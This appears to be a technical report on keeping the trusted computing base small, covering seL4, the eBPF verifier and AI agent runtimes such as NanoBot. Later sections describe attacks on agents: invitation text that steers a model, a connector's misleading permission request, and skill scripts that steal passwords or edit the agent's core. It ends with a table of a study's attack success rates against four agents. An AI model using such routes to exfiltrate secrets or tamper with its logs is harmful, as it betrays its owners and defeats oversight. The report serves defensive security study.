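# Minimising the trusted computing base of extensible autonomous systems

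## What a trusted computing base is and how a new component enlarges it

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is the set of hardware, software and people whose failure could break a stated security property. If the property is that a payroll file stays secret, the TCB includes the processor, the operating system kernel, the program that decides who may open the file, and the administrator who tells that program who works in payroll. A word processor that runs on the same machine under an ordinary account is normally outside the TCB, because the payroll file stays secret even if the word processor crashes or ruins its own documents. Calling a part of the system "trusted" means only that the property depends on it, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it.

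Engineers try to keep the TCB small because every part of it needs close examination. This is harder when a system keeps growing after its first deployment. An AI agent, in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, may gain a connector (a program that links it to an outside service), a skill (a package of written instructions, often with scripts) or a tool that it has written itself. This report calls any such later addition a component. The trusted core is the part of the TCB that belongs to the agent itself, such as its permission checker. It excludes the operating system and hardware below. The property holds even if a component outside the TCB is badly written or hostile. A component that ends up inside enlarges the TCB, and growth that nobody reviewed or recorded is called a silent expansion.

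### The reference monitor and the Orange Book

The idea arose because the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, with some of them writing their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that an expert panel considered the commercial systems of the day unfit for this. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to read, change or run something against a list of authorised kinds of access. The panel set three requirements for the monitor.

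- The checker must be tamper-proof.
- It must run on every access, with no second path around it. This property is complete mediation.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

Anderson concluded from the second requirement that any programs exempted from checking become part of the security apparatus, so they must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. This conclusion matters for any system that grows.

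GCOS III, the operating system of the HIS 635 computer, served as the example of failure. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program called on the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so mediation was incomplete. Treating the supervisor itself as the checker would not have solved the problem, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely. Several penetration exercises had also already succeeded against it.

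The term "trusted computing base" (TCB) entered official use with the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book, first published in August 1983. In the revised edition, the Department of Defense (1985) defined the TCB as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. Elements outside it "need not be trusted to maintain protection". Under this definition, enforcement depends both on the mechanisms and on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. The broader definition at the head of this section includes those administrators in the TCB.

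"TCB" is a wider term than "reference monitor". The Department of Defense chose it so that its criteria could also cover systems whose checker was too large or complex to meet the third requirement. Any system that enforces a policy therefore has a TCB, which may be the entire system. According to the Orange Book, when developers had added security to an existing design, the TCB tended to spread over much of the system. Evaluators could only test such a TCB, and no test of something so complex is exhaustive, so these systems had to go into the lower classes of the book's scale. Class B3, the second highest, required developers to put significant engineering effort into simplifying the TCB and removing modules not needed for protection.

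### Economy of mechanism and least privilege

Two design principles explain the benefit of a small TCB. Both are among the eight that Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) offered in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* because nobody had a method for building large systems without flaws.

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. That is good advice for any program, but protection mechanisms need it for a special reason. An error that opens an unwanted path does not show up in normal use, since ordinary users do not try improper paths. Somebody has to find it by inspecting the code line by line, and that is practical only for a small design. (In 2009 researchers went further and produced a mathematical proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel.)

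Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the investigation when someone misuses a privilege, because the auditor need only examine the programs that held it. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation marks a place where the design needs careful review.

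Both principles are half a century old, but they may matter more now. The blog post *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* takes up Dino Dai Zovi's claim that if AI makes it 10 to 100 times easier for attackers to find and exploit vulnerabilities, excess attack surface becomes a correspondingly larger liability. The multiplier is an assumption, and the post's author is building a product on these principles. Still, the direction of the argument seems right, because an oversized TCB does little harm only while its flaws are hard to find.

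### Inside for one property, outside for another

Whether a component belongs to the TCB depends on the security property being considered. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. The corresponding properties are confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a program can be in the TCB for one of them but not for another.

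A backup program that holds no key and receives files only after the core has encrypted them, for example, cannot disclose their contents, so it is outside the TCB for confidentiality. It can delete every copy, however, so it is inside the TCB for availability if those are the only copies. For integrity, the core will detect an altered copy if it attaches a cryptographic check value to each file, but it may still accept an old copy in place of the latest one unless it also keeps a record of versions.

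So the claim that a new component is "outside the TCB" is incomplete unless it specifies the property. The property is easy to leave out because the older literature tended to focus on secrecy. The Orange Book particularly emphasised preventing disclosure.

### A working test

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, described the TCB as the small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, and distinguished it from a much larger amount that "can misbehave without affecting security". The following test, which is this reference's own formulation, makes that distinction more precise.

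> A component is outside the TCB for property P if P holds however the component behaves, provided the trusted parts meet their specifications.

In symbols, let T be the trusted parts and c the component. Then c is outside the TCB for P when, for every program c′ that could stand in the place of c,

> (T meets its specification) ⇒ P holds with c′ in place of c.

An evaluator can apply this by imagining that an attacker has rewritten the component from scratch. The result then depends on the isolation boundary, the mechanism that stops the component from reaching memory, files or networks it was not given. Evidence that the real component behaved well in trials does not affect the result.

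The proviso about trusted parts leaves a loophole, because a developer can move almost any component outside the TCB by adding enough checking code to the core, and that code must then be correct too. A component therefore adds nothing to the TCB for P only if it passes the test and, as people tend to forget, the trusted parts and their specifications are unchanged.

Redundant checkers cause a different problem. Suppose two programs each inspect every outgoing message, and either can block it. The property "no forbidden message leaves" holds however one program behaves, provided the other works, so each passes the test on its own and seems to be outside the TCB. But the property fails if both programs fail together. The remedy is to apply the test to sets of parts as well as single parts, and to list the pair as a joint member of the TCB.

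How useful the pair is depends on what the two have in common. If they fail independently with probabilities p and q, both fail with probability pq. If they also share a part that fails with probability r and disables both when it fails, the probability that both fail becomes r + (1 − r)pq. With hypothetical values of 1% for p and q and 0.5% for r, the shared part raises that probability from 0.01% to about 0.51%.

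Redundancy can also help one security property at the expense of another. *The Rampart Toolkit for Building High-Integrity Services* (1995) concerns services that run as several copies and remain correct and available even if an attacker penetrates some of them, so neither integrity nor availability depends on any single copy. But *A Security Architecture for Fault-Tolerant Systems* points out that replication makes data and services harder to protect, and that this conflict is acute for the services of a TCB. For instance, if every copy holds the same secret, an attacker needs to penetrate only one to read it.

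### Size, authority and action surface

The size of the TCB, the authority of a component and the action surface can change independently, though discussions of agent security often conflate them. The size of the TCB is how much must work correctly for the property to hold, which lines of code measure only crudely. The authority of a component is the set of effects it can cause, regardless of what its developers intended. The action surface is the set of actions that a model is shown and can request, whether or not it is authorised to perform them.

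Economy of mechanism concerns the first of these and least privilege the second. A program's authority is hard to establish because it includes rights the program could obtain for itself. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this with the question of whether a user named O'Hara could by any means access a certain file. Answering it requires checking the file's access list, then whether O'Hara could change that list, then whether he could change who may change it, and so on.

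A short action surface may help a model choose well, but it doesn't limit the other two. If a developer removes "delete event" from the menu the model sees, the calendar connector can still delete events. A flaw in the connector, or a request that reaches it by another route, could make it do so.

### An invented example: adding a calendar connector

All figures in this example are invented. An agent runs on its owner's computer and makes small payments. Its trusted core has 6,000 lines of code and holds the private key that signs each payment. The security property is that this key never leaves the machine. The core keeps the key out of the model's input and refuses every request to read it, so the model is outside the TCB for this property. The model can request eight actions.

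The owner now wants the agent to read and create calendar events. The connector has 2,000 lines of code and uses eleven libraries that total another 38,000. In the first version, the developer loads it into the core's process as an ordinary plug-in. In the second, the connector runs in its own process and receives a capability token, an unforgeable value that grants whoever holds it a specific right over a specific resource. This token grants the right to contact one host, the calendar company's. The developer adds a 300-line gate to the core to start the process, enforce the token and read the replies.

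| | Before | Connector in the core's process | Separate process with a token for one host |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCB below the core | Processor, operating system, language runtime | The same | The same |
| TCB: the agent's own code | Core, 6,000 lines | Core, connector and eleven libraries, 46,000 lines | Core and gate, 6,300 lines |
| TCB: people | The owner; the publishers of the core and of everything below it | Also the publishers of the connector and its libraries | The same as before, but the owner must also grant the right token |
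| Authority of the connector | None | Everything the core can do, including reading the key and contacting any host | Contacting one host and exchanging messages with the core |
| Action surface | 8 actions | 10 actions | 10 actions |

The model can take the same actions in both versions, so someone who looked only at the action surface would see no difference. But in the first version, the agent's share of the TCB is more than seven times its former size, and any of the 40,000 new lines could copy the key out of the core's memory and send it away.

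The second version passes the test because the key stays on the machine even if an attacker rewrites the connector. It still adds the gate to the trusted code, but this is largely a one-time addition. If the next connector can use the same gate unchanged, it adds no trusted code, only another token that the owner has to set up correctly.

However, the connector reads the owner's appointments, so it is inside the TCB for their confidentiality, as is the calendar company. If the core waits for a reply with no time limit, a stalled connector can halt the agent, so the connector is inside the TCB for availability too. The text of an invitation also reaches the language model and might prompt it to request one of the other eight actions. Whether a property such as "the agent pays only genuine bills" still holds then depends on whether the model counts as trusted, a question that arises with the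 agent runtime NanoBot.

### How the TCB grows without a decision

A trusted computing base can grow unnoticed in at least six ways. Counting lines of the core's source code would reliably reveal only one of them, the growth of the checker itself.

**Code loaded into the trusted process.** This is the plug-in version of the calendar connector. It is convenient because a direct call is easier to write than an exchange of messages between processes. But Saltzer and Schroeder, writing about the operating systems of their day, advised designers who had the choice to put a new function in a library that each user can treat as his own, rather than in the supervisor that all users share. A user who doubts the function can then replace it or do without it.

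Someone may have reviewed the connector when the owner installed it, but a different version may arrive a month later. The Orange Book called for re-evaluation after any change that could affect the integrity of the protection mechanisms. For its highest class, A1, it also required procedures to ensure that the updates customers receive match the master copies exactly. A modern counterpart is a registry that records each component's publisher, exact bytes and permissions. Matching bytes show where an update came from, but not that it is harmless. Anderson warned that where the manufacturer maintains the software, nobody can guarantee the absence of a hidden "trap door". *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* adds that a small trusted program is of little use unless one can prove that it is the program actually running, because an attacker could substitute a lookalike.

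The eleven libraries may load others, and the tools that build them also matter. Anderson wanted compilers either certified as free of trap doors or subject to independent checks of their output. An isolation boundary keeps a connector and its libraries outside the core, but installing the connector can still change the code the core runs. Suppose the connector needs a newer version of a date-handling library that the core also uses, and the installer upgrades the copy they share. The core then runs code that nobody chose for it, even though the connector never entered its process.

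Adding a parser or an exception to the gate enlarges the trusted computing base. The gate has to interpret replies from a connector that may be hostile. If the developer later wants the core to display repeating appointments neatly, it will have to interpret those too, and each new format adds trusted code that is exposed to an attacker's input. Exceptions are worse because they look like simplifications. By Anderson's argument, a rule that lets read-only calendar requests skip the permission check for speed makes the exempted code part of the security apparatus. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary even of remembering the result of an earlier check, since the owner may have withdrawn the permission in the meantime.

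Widening a default permission can enlarge the trusted computing base without changing any component's code. Suppose each new connector can at first read only its own folder. Several stop working, so the developer changes the default to the owner's whole home folder, which contains the file with the signing key. The calendar connector can now read the key and send it to the one host it may contact, although its code and token are unchanged. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended starting from no access and granting permissions explicitly, because mistakes then tend to be noticed. A program that lacks a permission it needs fails, whereas one with an unnecessary permission keeps working, so the mistake is easier to miss.

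Many systems ask their owner to confirm a new permission, which makes the owner part of the TCB even if the owner cannot judge the request. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people make errors when they have to translate their own idea of what needs protecting into a radically different language, and a list of forty technical permissions is such a language. Another problem arises if the component supplies the explanation. Suppose the connector requests the home folder "to attach documents to meetings" and the owner, who cannot check this, agrees. Whether the key stays on the machine now depends on whether the connector's description was honest, so the connector fails the test even though every program in the core worked as specified. A second approver who reads the same description adds little because the two approvers, like two checkers with a shared part, are not independent.

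## Operating-system kernels: drivers outside seL4 and eBPF programs inside Linux

An operating-system kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware. A fault anywhere in the kernel can undo the protections of all the software running on it, so the whole kernel belongs to the TCB for almost any security property. Kernels also have to be extended, because a new network card needs a driver, and an administrator may want to filter traffic or find out why a server is slow without restarting the server.

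seL4 and Linux meet this need in opposite ways. seL4, the small kernel that researchers proved correct in 2009, keeps drivers and services outside the kernel, as processes with no special privileges, much like the second version of the calendar connector. Linux has a mechanism, eBPF, that loads small programs into the kernel itself once a part of the kernel, the verifier, has checked them. The calendar example had no counterpart to this. It would be a connector that runs inside the core's process, but only after the core has examined its code and found nothing dangerous.

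### How seL4 confines a driver

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that its designers left out everything that can work in an unprivileged process. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, lists what remains: threads, address spaces, calls between processes, a way to synchronise them, limits on processor time, and the handling of interrupts and hardware exceptions. There is no file system and there are no device drivers. The kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, whereas a mainstream operating system has tens of millions.

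In seL4, a process can affect something outside itself only by using a capability, a token that gives access to a single object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel. The kernel stores capabilities in its own protected objects, so a process can use the ones it holds but cannot forge others.

1. When the system starts, the kernel hands capabilities for all free memory to the first user process, the global resource manager.
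2. The manager converts some of that memory into the kernel objects that a new process needs, such as page tables and a container for its capabilities.
3. It maps the driver's code and the network card's control registers into the new process, and adds capabilities for the card's interrupt and for one channel to the network service.
4. The driver starts. If it tries to reach anything else, the kernel refuses because the driver has no capability for it. The manager can later revoke what it granted, which also invalidates any capabilities derived from the grant.

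Adding a driver does not change the seL4 kernel's code. The driver also cannot use up the kernel's memory, because the kernel has no memory pool of its own. A process must supply the memory for anything the kernel stores on its behalf.

The manager remains trusted, however. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) states that memory allocation stays in the TCB when it is moved out of the kernel, but can then be verified separately. Confinement also adds time, because every exchange between a driver and its clients crosses a process boundary. Klein and colleagues measured 224 processor cycles, or about 0.4 microseconds, for a one-way message on a 532 MHz ARM chip.

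### The proof and its price

To prove the kernel correct, Klein and colleagues wrote an abstract specification of what each system call does, a more detailed executable specification, and the kernel itself, which then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. They proved that the C code refines the abstract specification, meaning that the specification permits everything the code can do. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked every step. In their model, a user process may make any change to anything it has access to. The theorem therefore covers every program that could run in place of the driver, including a malicious one, as the test for leaving the TCB requires.

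The 200,000-line proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into work specific to seL4 and the rest mostly into tools and libraries. Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the team began verifying it in earnest, and verification exposed another 144.

By 2026 the proofs had grown to well over a million lines. According to Heiser, the effort of proof rises with the square of the specification's size. This gives seL4's developers an unusually strong reason to refuse new kernel functions. They do accept some, including support for mixed-criticality systems, in which urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor under strict time budgets. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) records a correctness proof for this feature on 64-bit RISC-V processors, with the proof for 64-bit Arm in progress.

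The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the basic kernel on 64-bit Arm now has proofs of correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The security proofs for that architecture had to cover two kinds of kernel object that earlier proofs did not, virtual processors and floating-point units. Barry (2026) explained in a conference talk that the contents of these objects may remain in the processor's registers when the kernel switches from one process to another, so the team needed new proof techniques to show that nothing leaks. As of March 2026, all the proofs applied only to a single processor core.

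seL4 is therefore verified only in particular configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a fix for a defect that let a suitably privileged thread crash the kernel. The defect had been present since version 4.0.0, but only in unverified configurations for x86 processors with hardware virtualisation enabled. Version 17.0.0 followed an audit of code that the proofs do not cover, and also contained security fixes. Anthropic, an AI company, had reported several of the problems.

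### What seL4 still has to trust

By the definition used here, a verified kernel is still part of the TCB on a running machine, because the proof would not stop an attacker's substitute kernel from starting. The proof is nevertheless a very good reason to rely on the kernel. Heiser writes that verification takes the kernel out of the TCB, since nobody has to trust what someone has proved, and that is a reasonable way to describe the source code.

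On at least some processors, seL4's TCB no longer includes the compiler. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. A separate set of tools now proves, for each build, that the machine code matches the C code, and a compiler error would make that proof fail. These tools are in the TCB in place of a compiler of several hundred thousand lines.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists other assumptions behind the proofs, including the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, about 1,200 lines of startup code, processor cache management, and the hardware itself. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, through which a program can infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

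For a system that grows, the most important assumption concerns devices that can write to memory by themselves. A network card typically uses direct memory access (DMA) to copy incoming data into memory at an address the driver supplies. The processor's memory protection checks only what the processor does, so a hostile driver could give the card an address inside the kernel and have it overwrite the kernel's memory. This second path around the checker runs through input and output, as it did in GCOS III in the 1970s.

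One remedy is to verify the driver, which puts it in the TCB but gives good reason to rely on it. The other is to use an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach. The driver can then stay outside the TCB, but the TCB must include the IOMMU and the code that programs it. That code currently has no proof, because according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified configurations accounts for address translation for devices.

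LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, uses both small drivers and isolation. Its driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same hardware. If no native driver exists, LionsOS can run the Linux one unmodified in a virtual machine, with an IOMMU to confine the device. Heiser still advises against this for safety-critical devices. The rest of the system is safe from the driver, but anything that needs the device to work depends on all the Linux code in that virtual machine.

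### How Linux checks an eBPF program

An eBPF program arrives in the kernel as bytecode, a simple instruction set that does not depend on the processor. The verifier examines it before it runs. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give a small example that illustrates most of the process. The program has an 800-byte buffer and wants to store two stack traces in it, one directly after the other. (A stack trace lists the function calls in progress at some moment.)

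The verifier first checks control flow. It follows every possible execution path and must establish that each one ends, because a program that looped forever inside the kernel could freeze the machine. The number of paths can grow very quickly, so the kernel limits program size and complexity, and developers sometimes have to split large programs.

Along each path, the verifier tracks the range of values that each register could hold and which of its bits must be 0 or 1. In the example, the program calls a function that writes the first trace and returns its length, or a negative number on error. The program stops if the result is negative. On the path that continues, the verifier can conclude that the length, n, is between 0 and 800.

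It uses these ranges to check memory bounds. For each access it takes the furthest possible starting point and the greatest possible length, and compares their sum with the size of the buffer. The first trace starts at 0 and has at most 800 bytes, so it fits. The second starts at n and has at most 800 − n bytes, so it ends at byte 800 at the latest, whatever n is:

> n + (800 − n) = 800

But the verifier stores the two ranges separately, without recording that both depend on n. From a start between 0 and 800 and a length between 0 and 800, it calculates that the write might reach byte 1,600, so it rejects a safe program. This error wastes the developer's time, but accepting an unsafe program can give an attacker control of the kernel.

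An eBPF program reaches the rest of the kernel largely through helper functions, which are ordinary kernel functions that developers have made available to eBPF programs. The last part of the verifier's check covers calls to these functions and their consequences. For example, a program may hold only one lock at a time and must release it before it ends. A just-in-time compiler then translates the approved bytecode into machine code, and the kernel attaches the result to an event such as the arrival of a network packet.

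One security property is that no eBPF program writes to kernel memory it was not given. The program is outside the TCB for this property, because if an attacker rewrites it, the verifier either rejects the new version or establishes that it is harmless in this respect. The TCB instead includes the verifier, the compiler and the helpers. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) points out that a compiler defect can make the machine code behave differently from the bytecode that the verifier approved, and the helpers run unverified with the kernel's full authority. The program itself may still be in the TCB for other properties, such as keeping the machine reachable, since a packet filter that discards every packet can pass all these checks.

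### Growth of the verifier and the helpers

The verifier has let unsafe programs through. Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel extension verification is untenable*, describe CVE-2022-23222, a flaw in which the verifier omitted a check on certain pointer values. An unprivileged user could exploit this to do forbidden pointer arithmetic, then read and write any kernel memory and take over the machine. They searched the kernel's change history for 2021 and 2022 and confirmed 40 security-related bugs by hand, 22 in the verifier and 18 in the helpers.

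Both parts have grown since the verifier first appeared in Linux 3.18 in 2014. Letting one eBPF function call another added 500 lines to the verifier, which had more than 22,000 by Linux 6.11 in 2024. The verifier also extends beyond its main source file. pchaigno (2019), who tracks its size, had to add a second file to the count because Linux 5.5 began using type information to check programs that trace the kernel. The kernel's safety then depended on the code that describes data types, which a count of the original file alone would have missed.

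Linux 5.18 had 249 helpers, and developers were adding roughly 50 every two years. Some are trivial, but Jia and colleagues traced which other kernel functions each helper could call and found that 34.5% of the helpers reached at least 500, and one reached more than 4,800. All of that code was already in the kernel and therefore trusted, but it only had to work for careful callers elsewhere in the kernel. Now it also has to withstand whatever an eBPF program passes to it.

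Jia and colleagues demonstrated the difference with two programs that the verifier accepted. The first crashed the kernel by passing a helper a structure containing an invalid pointer, which the verifier had not checked. The second nested calls to a helper that loops. The verifier is supposed to guarantee that programs end, but the researchers let this one run for 800 seconds and calculated that a version with deeper nesting would run for millions of years.

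Programs that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. Chintamaneni, Somaraju and Williams, in *Unsafe kernel extension composition via BPF program nesting*, observe that the verifier checks each program separately. If one program triggers another through a helper, the two share a kernel stack of limited size, and nothing has checked their combined use of it.

According to Jia and colleagues, kernel developers have rejected proposals to let unprivileged users load verified eBPF programs. They seem unwilling to rely on the verifier to stop a determined attacker, so in practice the people who may load eBPF programs are still in the TCB, at least to some extent.

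A natural response is to prove the verifier correct. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) found no comprehensive formal study of whether the verifier's guarantees hold, and noted that its code changes heavily in every release. Researchers have instead proved parts of it correct. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) presents a new algorithm, now in Linux 6.18, for working out which bits of a product are certain. A tool called Agni translates the kernel's range-tracking code into logic and checks that the ranges are sound, and the verifier's developers now run it as part of their routine tests. *BeePL* (2025) focuses on the programs themselves, with a formal definition of a safe eBPF program and a language whose compiler is meant to produce only such programs.

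Jia and colleagues propose removing the verifier from the kernel. Developers would write extensions in the safe subset of Rust, a trusted compiler outside the kernel would check and sign them, and the kernel would check only the signature. Run-time mechanisms such as timers would stop programs that ran too long. This makes the kernel smaller but adds the Rust compiler and whoever holds the signing key to the TCB, so it is less clear whether the TCB as a whole gets smaller.

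### Smaller checkers: fault isolation and proofs

The verifier is large because it has to work out for itself why a program is safe. Two ideas from the 1990s avoid most of that work.

Software fault isolation, which dates from 1993, confines a program's writes to its own region of memory. A tool rewrites the program, adding instructions that adjust each address before the program uses it. If the region runs from address 0x50000000 to 0x50FFFFFF, the added instructions keep the last 24 bits of the address and set the first eight to 0x50. A correct address stays the same, and a wrong one is changed to an address inside the region, where a write can damage only the program's own data. Jumps get similar treatment, and the program can leave its region only through fixed entry points.

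Before loading the program, a checker confirms that these instructions are present and that no jump can skip them. This check doesn't depend on n or 800 − n, so the checker can be small. The rewriting tool stays outside the TCB because the checker would reject its mistakes. Every guarded write takes a little extra work. The functions behind the entry points are trusted in the same way as eBPF's helpers.

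Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the mid-1990s, requires the supplier of a program to include a formal proof that it is safe. Finding the proof may take large and sophisticated software, but the recipient only has to check it, which is a mechanical process. The recipient therefore does not need to trust the software that found the proof.

The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), a recent research system, brings this idea to Linux. When the verifier cannot show that an access is safe, as with the second stack trace, it writes down what would have to be true for the access to go wrong. Let P be what it knows about the path (here, that n is between 0 and 800) and C the safety condition (that the write ends by byte 800). The kernel sends the formula

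> P ∧ ¬C

to a solver outside the kernel. If the solver can prove that this is contradictory, C holds whenever P does, and the program is safe. For the example, the proof has 33 steps and occupies 852 bytes. A checker in the kernel goes through it step by step.

That checker has about 5,000 lines of C, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. Some steps were not checked at all. Another bug came from a rule that is correct for ordinary numbers but fails in fixed-width arithmetic. The rule replaces a comparison of two products, y × a < x × a, with a comparison of y and x that takes account of the sign of a. With 8-bit signed numbers, 64 × 2 wraps round to −128, which is less than 0 × 2, although 64 is not less than 0. Because anything can be proved from a false statement, the researchers could build a 13-step proof on this one that BCF's checker accepted as evidence for the safety of any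 access, even though the checker is much smaller than what it checks.

Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid certificates, never corrupts memory, and finishes in time proportional to its input. It was 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker in the kernel. The remaining trusted components are the verifier that writes the formula, the C compiler, a program that prints the verified code as C, and the formal definitions of arithmetic, of the C subset and of the kernel functions that Keel calls.

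Cai and colleagues used AI systems to help write the proofs, which run to more than 65,000 lines for the C code alone. Using AI for the proofs does not add it to the TCB, because the proof assistant Lean checks every proof. But the same systems also helped write the printing program, which is trusted, so a mistake there could survive unless a person or a test catches it.

### When checking shrinks the trusted base

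Suppose that n programs of c lines each would otherwise run in the kernel unchecked. Let the checker have V lines, and let each new program require v more trusted lines on average, for a new rule or a new helper. Unchecked loading adds nc lines to the TCB and checked loading adds V + nv, so checking produces a smaller TCB when

> n(c − v) > V.

Suppose V is 22,000 lines, roughly the size of the Linux verifier, and each program has 500 lines, an invented figure. If new programs need no new trusted code, checking them leaves less code to trust than running them unchecked from the 45th program onward. If each needs 400 lines of new trusted code, this happens from the 221st. If each needs 500 or more, it never happens. The calculation leaves out the compiler and the existing helpers. It also treats all lines as equally dangerous, which overstates the verifier's relative risk, because many people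 examine the verifier, while the programs may come from strangers. Still, it shows that v matters more than V in the long run, because the verifier is already in the kernel and the trusted code added with each further program depends on v.

Some recent designs try to reduce this number. Keel keeps its mathematical rules in a table, separate from the code that applies them. Its developers added 13 rules without changing any C function, and each rule needed its own machine-checked proof, which prevents a false rule from being accepted as one was in BCF. *Kops* (2026) lets developers add new eBPF operations as kernel modules. The trusted base still grows, but beyond a shared enforcement core, each operation adds only the code that emits its machine instructions, so a reviewer can see exactly where the growth is.

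With isolation, v can be close to zero without any such effort. The seL4 kernel can confine a driver without analysing it, so a more complicated driver does not require a more complicated kernel. A checker does have to analyse the programs it checks, so when developers want to write richer ones, either the checker must be extended to handle them or someone must provide a helper that does the job unchecked. Linux developers have done both. The same pressure applies to type checking agent-written programs.

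On the other hand, crossing an isolation boundary takes time. An eBPF program that inspects every packet can work directly on the kernel's data, whereas a separate process would need a message or shared memory. For frequent, simple work, such as counting or filtering packets, a checker for a deliberately limited language is probably better. A driver or a whole file system is too complicated for a small checker to analyse, so isolation seems clearly preferable, provided that the device cannot write to memory outside the boundary.

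## NanoBot: moving an agent's functions out of its core

seL4's designers kept drivers out of the kernel, which made the kernel small enough to verify and prevented drivers from damaging it. NanoBot, an open-source AI agent written in Python, has a similar design. Its core has fewer than 6,000 lines, and tools outside the core provide most of its functions. But moving a tool's code out of the core doesn't limit what the tool can do, so an agent with a small core can still have a large TCB. Unlike kernels, agents also contain a language model that chooses the next action, and researchers disagree about whether the model belongs to the TCB.

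### The loop and what NanoBot keeps in it

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot act by itself. The software around it, called the agent runtime, carries out the actions specified in that text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works when a user asks for a spreadsheet of next week's weather forecast.

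1. The message arrives through a gateway, which checks whether the sender may talk to the agent.
2. The runtime assembles the model's input from standing instructions, relevant memories (such as the user's location), descriptions of the available tools and skills, and the message itself.
3. The model replies with a request for a tool, here a weather service. The runtime extracts the tool's name and arguments and runs it.
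4. The runtime appends the result to the input and calls the model again, which now asks for the tool that writes spreadsheets.
5. When the model signals that it has finished, or the loop reaches its maximum number of steps, the runtime sends the user a reply.

A tool is a program with defined arguments. A skill's instructions do not fix which tools the model will call, so the same skill can lead to different calls in different circumstances.

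NanoBot's core does little more than run this loop. Most of the agent's standard functions are tools that use the same interface as third-party tools. A reviewer can realistically read the whole core, and a developer can add a tool without changing it. seL4's kernel is about twice as long, but comparing the two lengths understates NanoBot's TCB. seL4 runs directly on the hardware, while NanoBot's core needs a Python interpreter, libraries and an ordinary operating system, all of which stay in the TCB.

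### A skill that leaves the core and keeps its privileges

According to Pirch and colleagues, moving a function out of the core improves security only if the function loses privilege and its interactions with the core go through a check. Otherwise the developer has moved the complexity without reducing any component's authority. A microkernel such as seL4 meets both conditions, but an agent runtime usually starts a tool with the rights of the user who started the agent.

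In an invented example, an agent's core has 6,000 lines of code, and 900 of those lines extract data from PDF receipts and enter it in an expenses sheet. The developer moves the 900 lines into a skill, as a script, and adds 40 lines to the core to find and run the script. The security property is that the user's email password, stored in a file in the home folder, reaches only the email provider.

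When the user asks for an expenses sheet, the model calls the shell tool, which runs the script as a separate process under the user's account. The script can therefore read the password file and send its contents anywhere. It may also inherit any keys that the runtime keeps in environment variables. If the user also owns the agent's source files, the script can edit them, and the altered core will run the next time the agent starts. The script is inside the TCB because an attacker who rewrote it could steal the password.

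With K lines in the original core, m lines moved and g lines added, the counts are:

> Lines in the core: K − m + g = 5,140
>
> Lines of the agent's code in the TCB: K + g = 6,040

The move makes the core 14% smaller but the TCB slightly larger. If somebody else now maintains the skill, the TCB also includes that person. A hostile PDF that exploits a flaw in the script can do as much damage as before.

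If the script ran in a sandbox with only the receipts, no network access and no inherited keys, the TCB would shrink to 5,140 lines plus whatever enforces the boundary. The 40 added lines would then have to do more, because the core would need to check the sheet that the script returned. The saving therefore comes from the sandbox, and moving the code only makes the sandbox possible.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

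To test how well such protections work in practice, Pirch and colleagues attacked four agents, each the most popular of its kind on GitHub. OpenClaw offers the widest range of functions. IronClaw reimplements the same idea in Rust, mainly for security. NanoBot represents minimal designs, and NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

The attackers could send the agent messages or supply a skill, but had no direct access to the machine. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset to a clean state before every attack. They used eBPF programs to watch the agent and every process it started, so they could see whether a file had changed without relying on the agent's account. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of up to three attempts. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of those that applied to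 each agent.

| Target of the attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | NanoBot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running injected commands or downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent's code, instructions and settings, and secrets on the host | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
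| Logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

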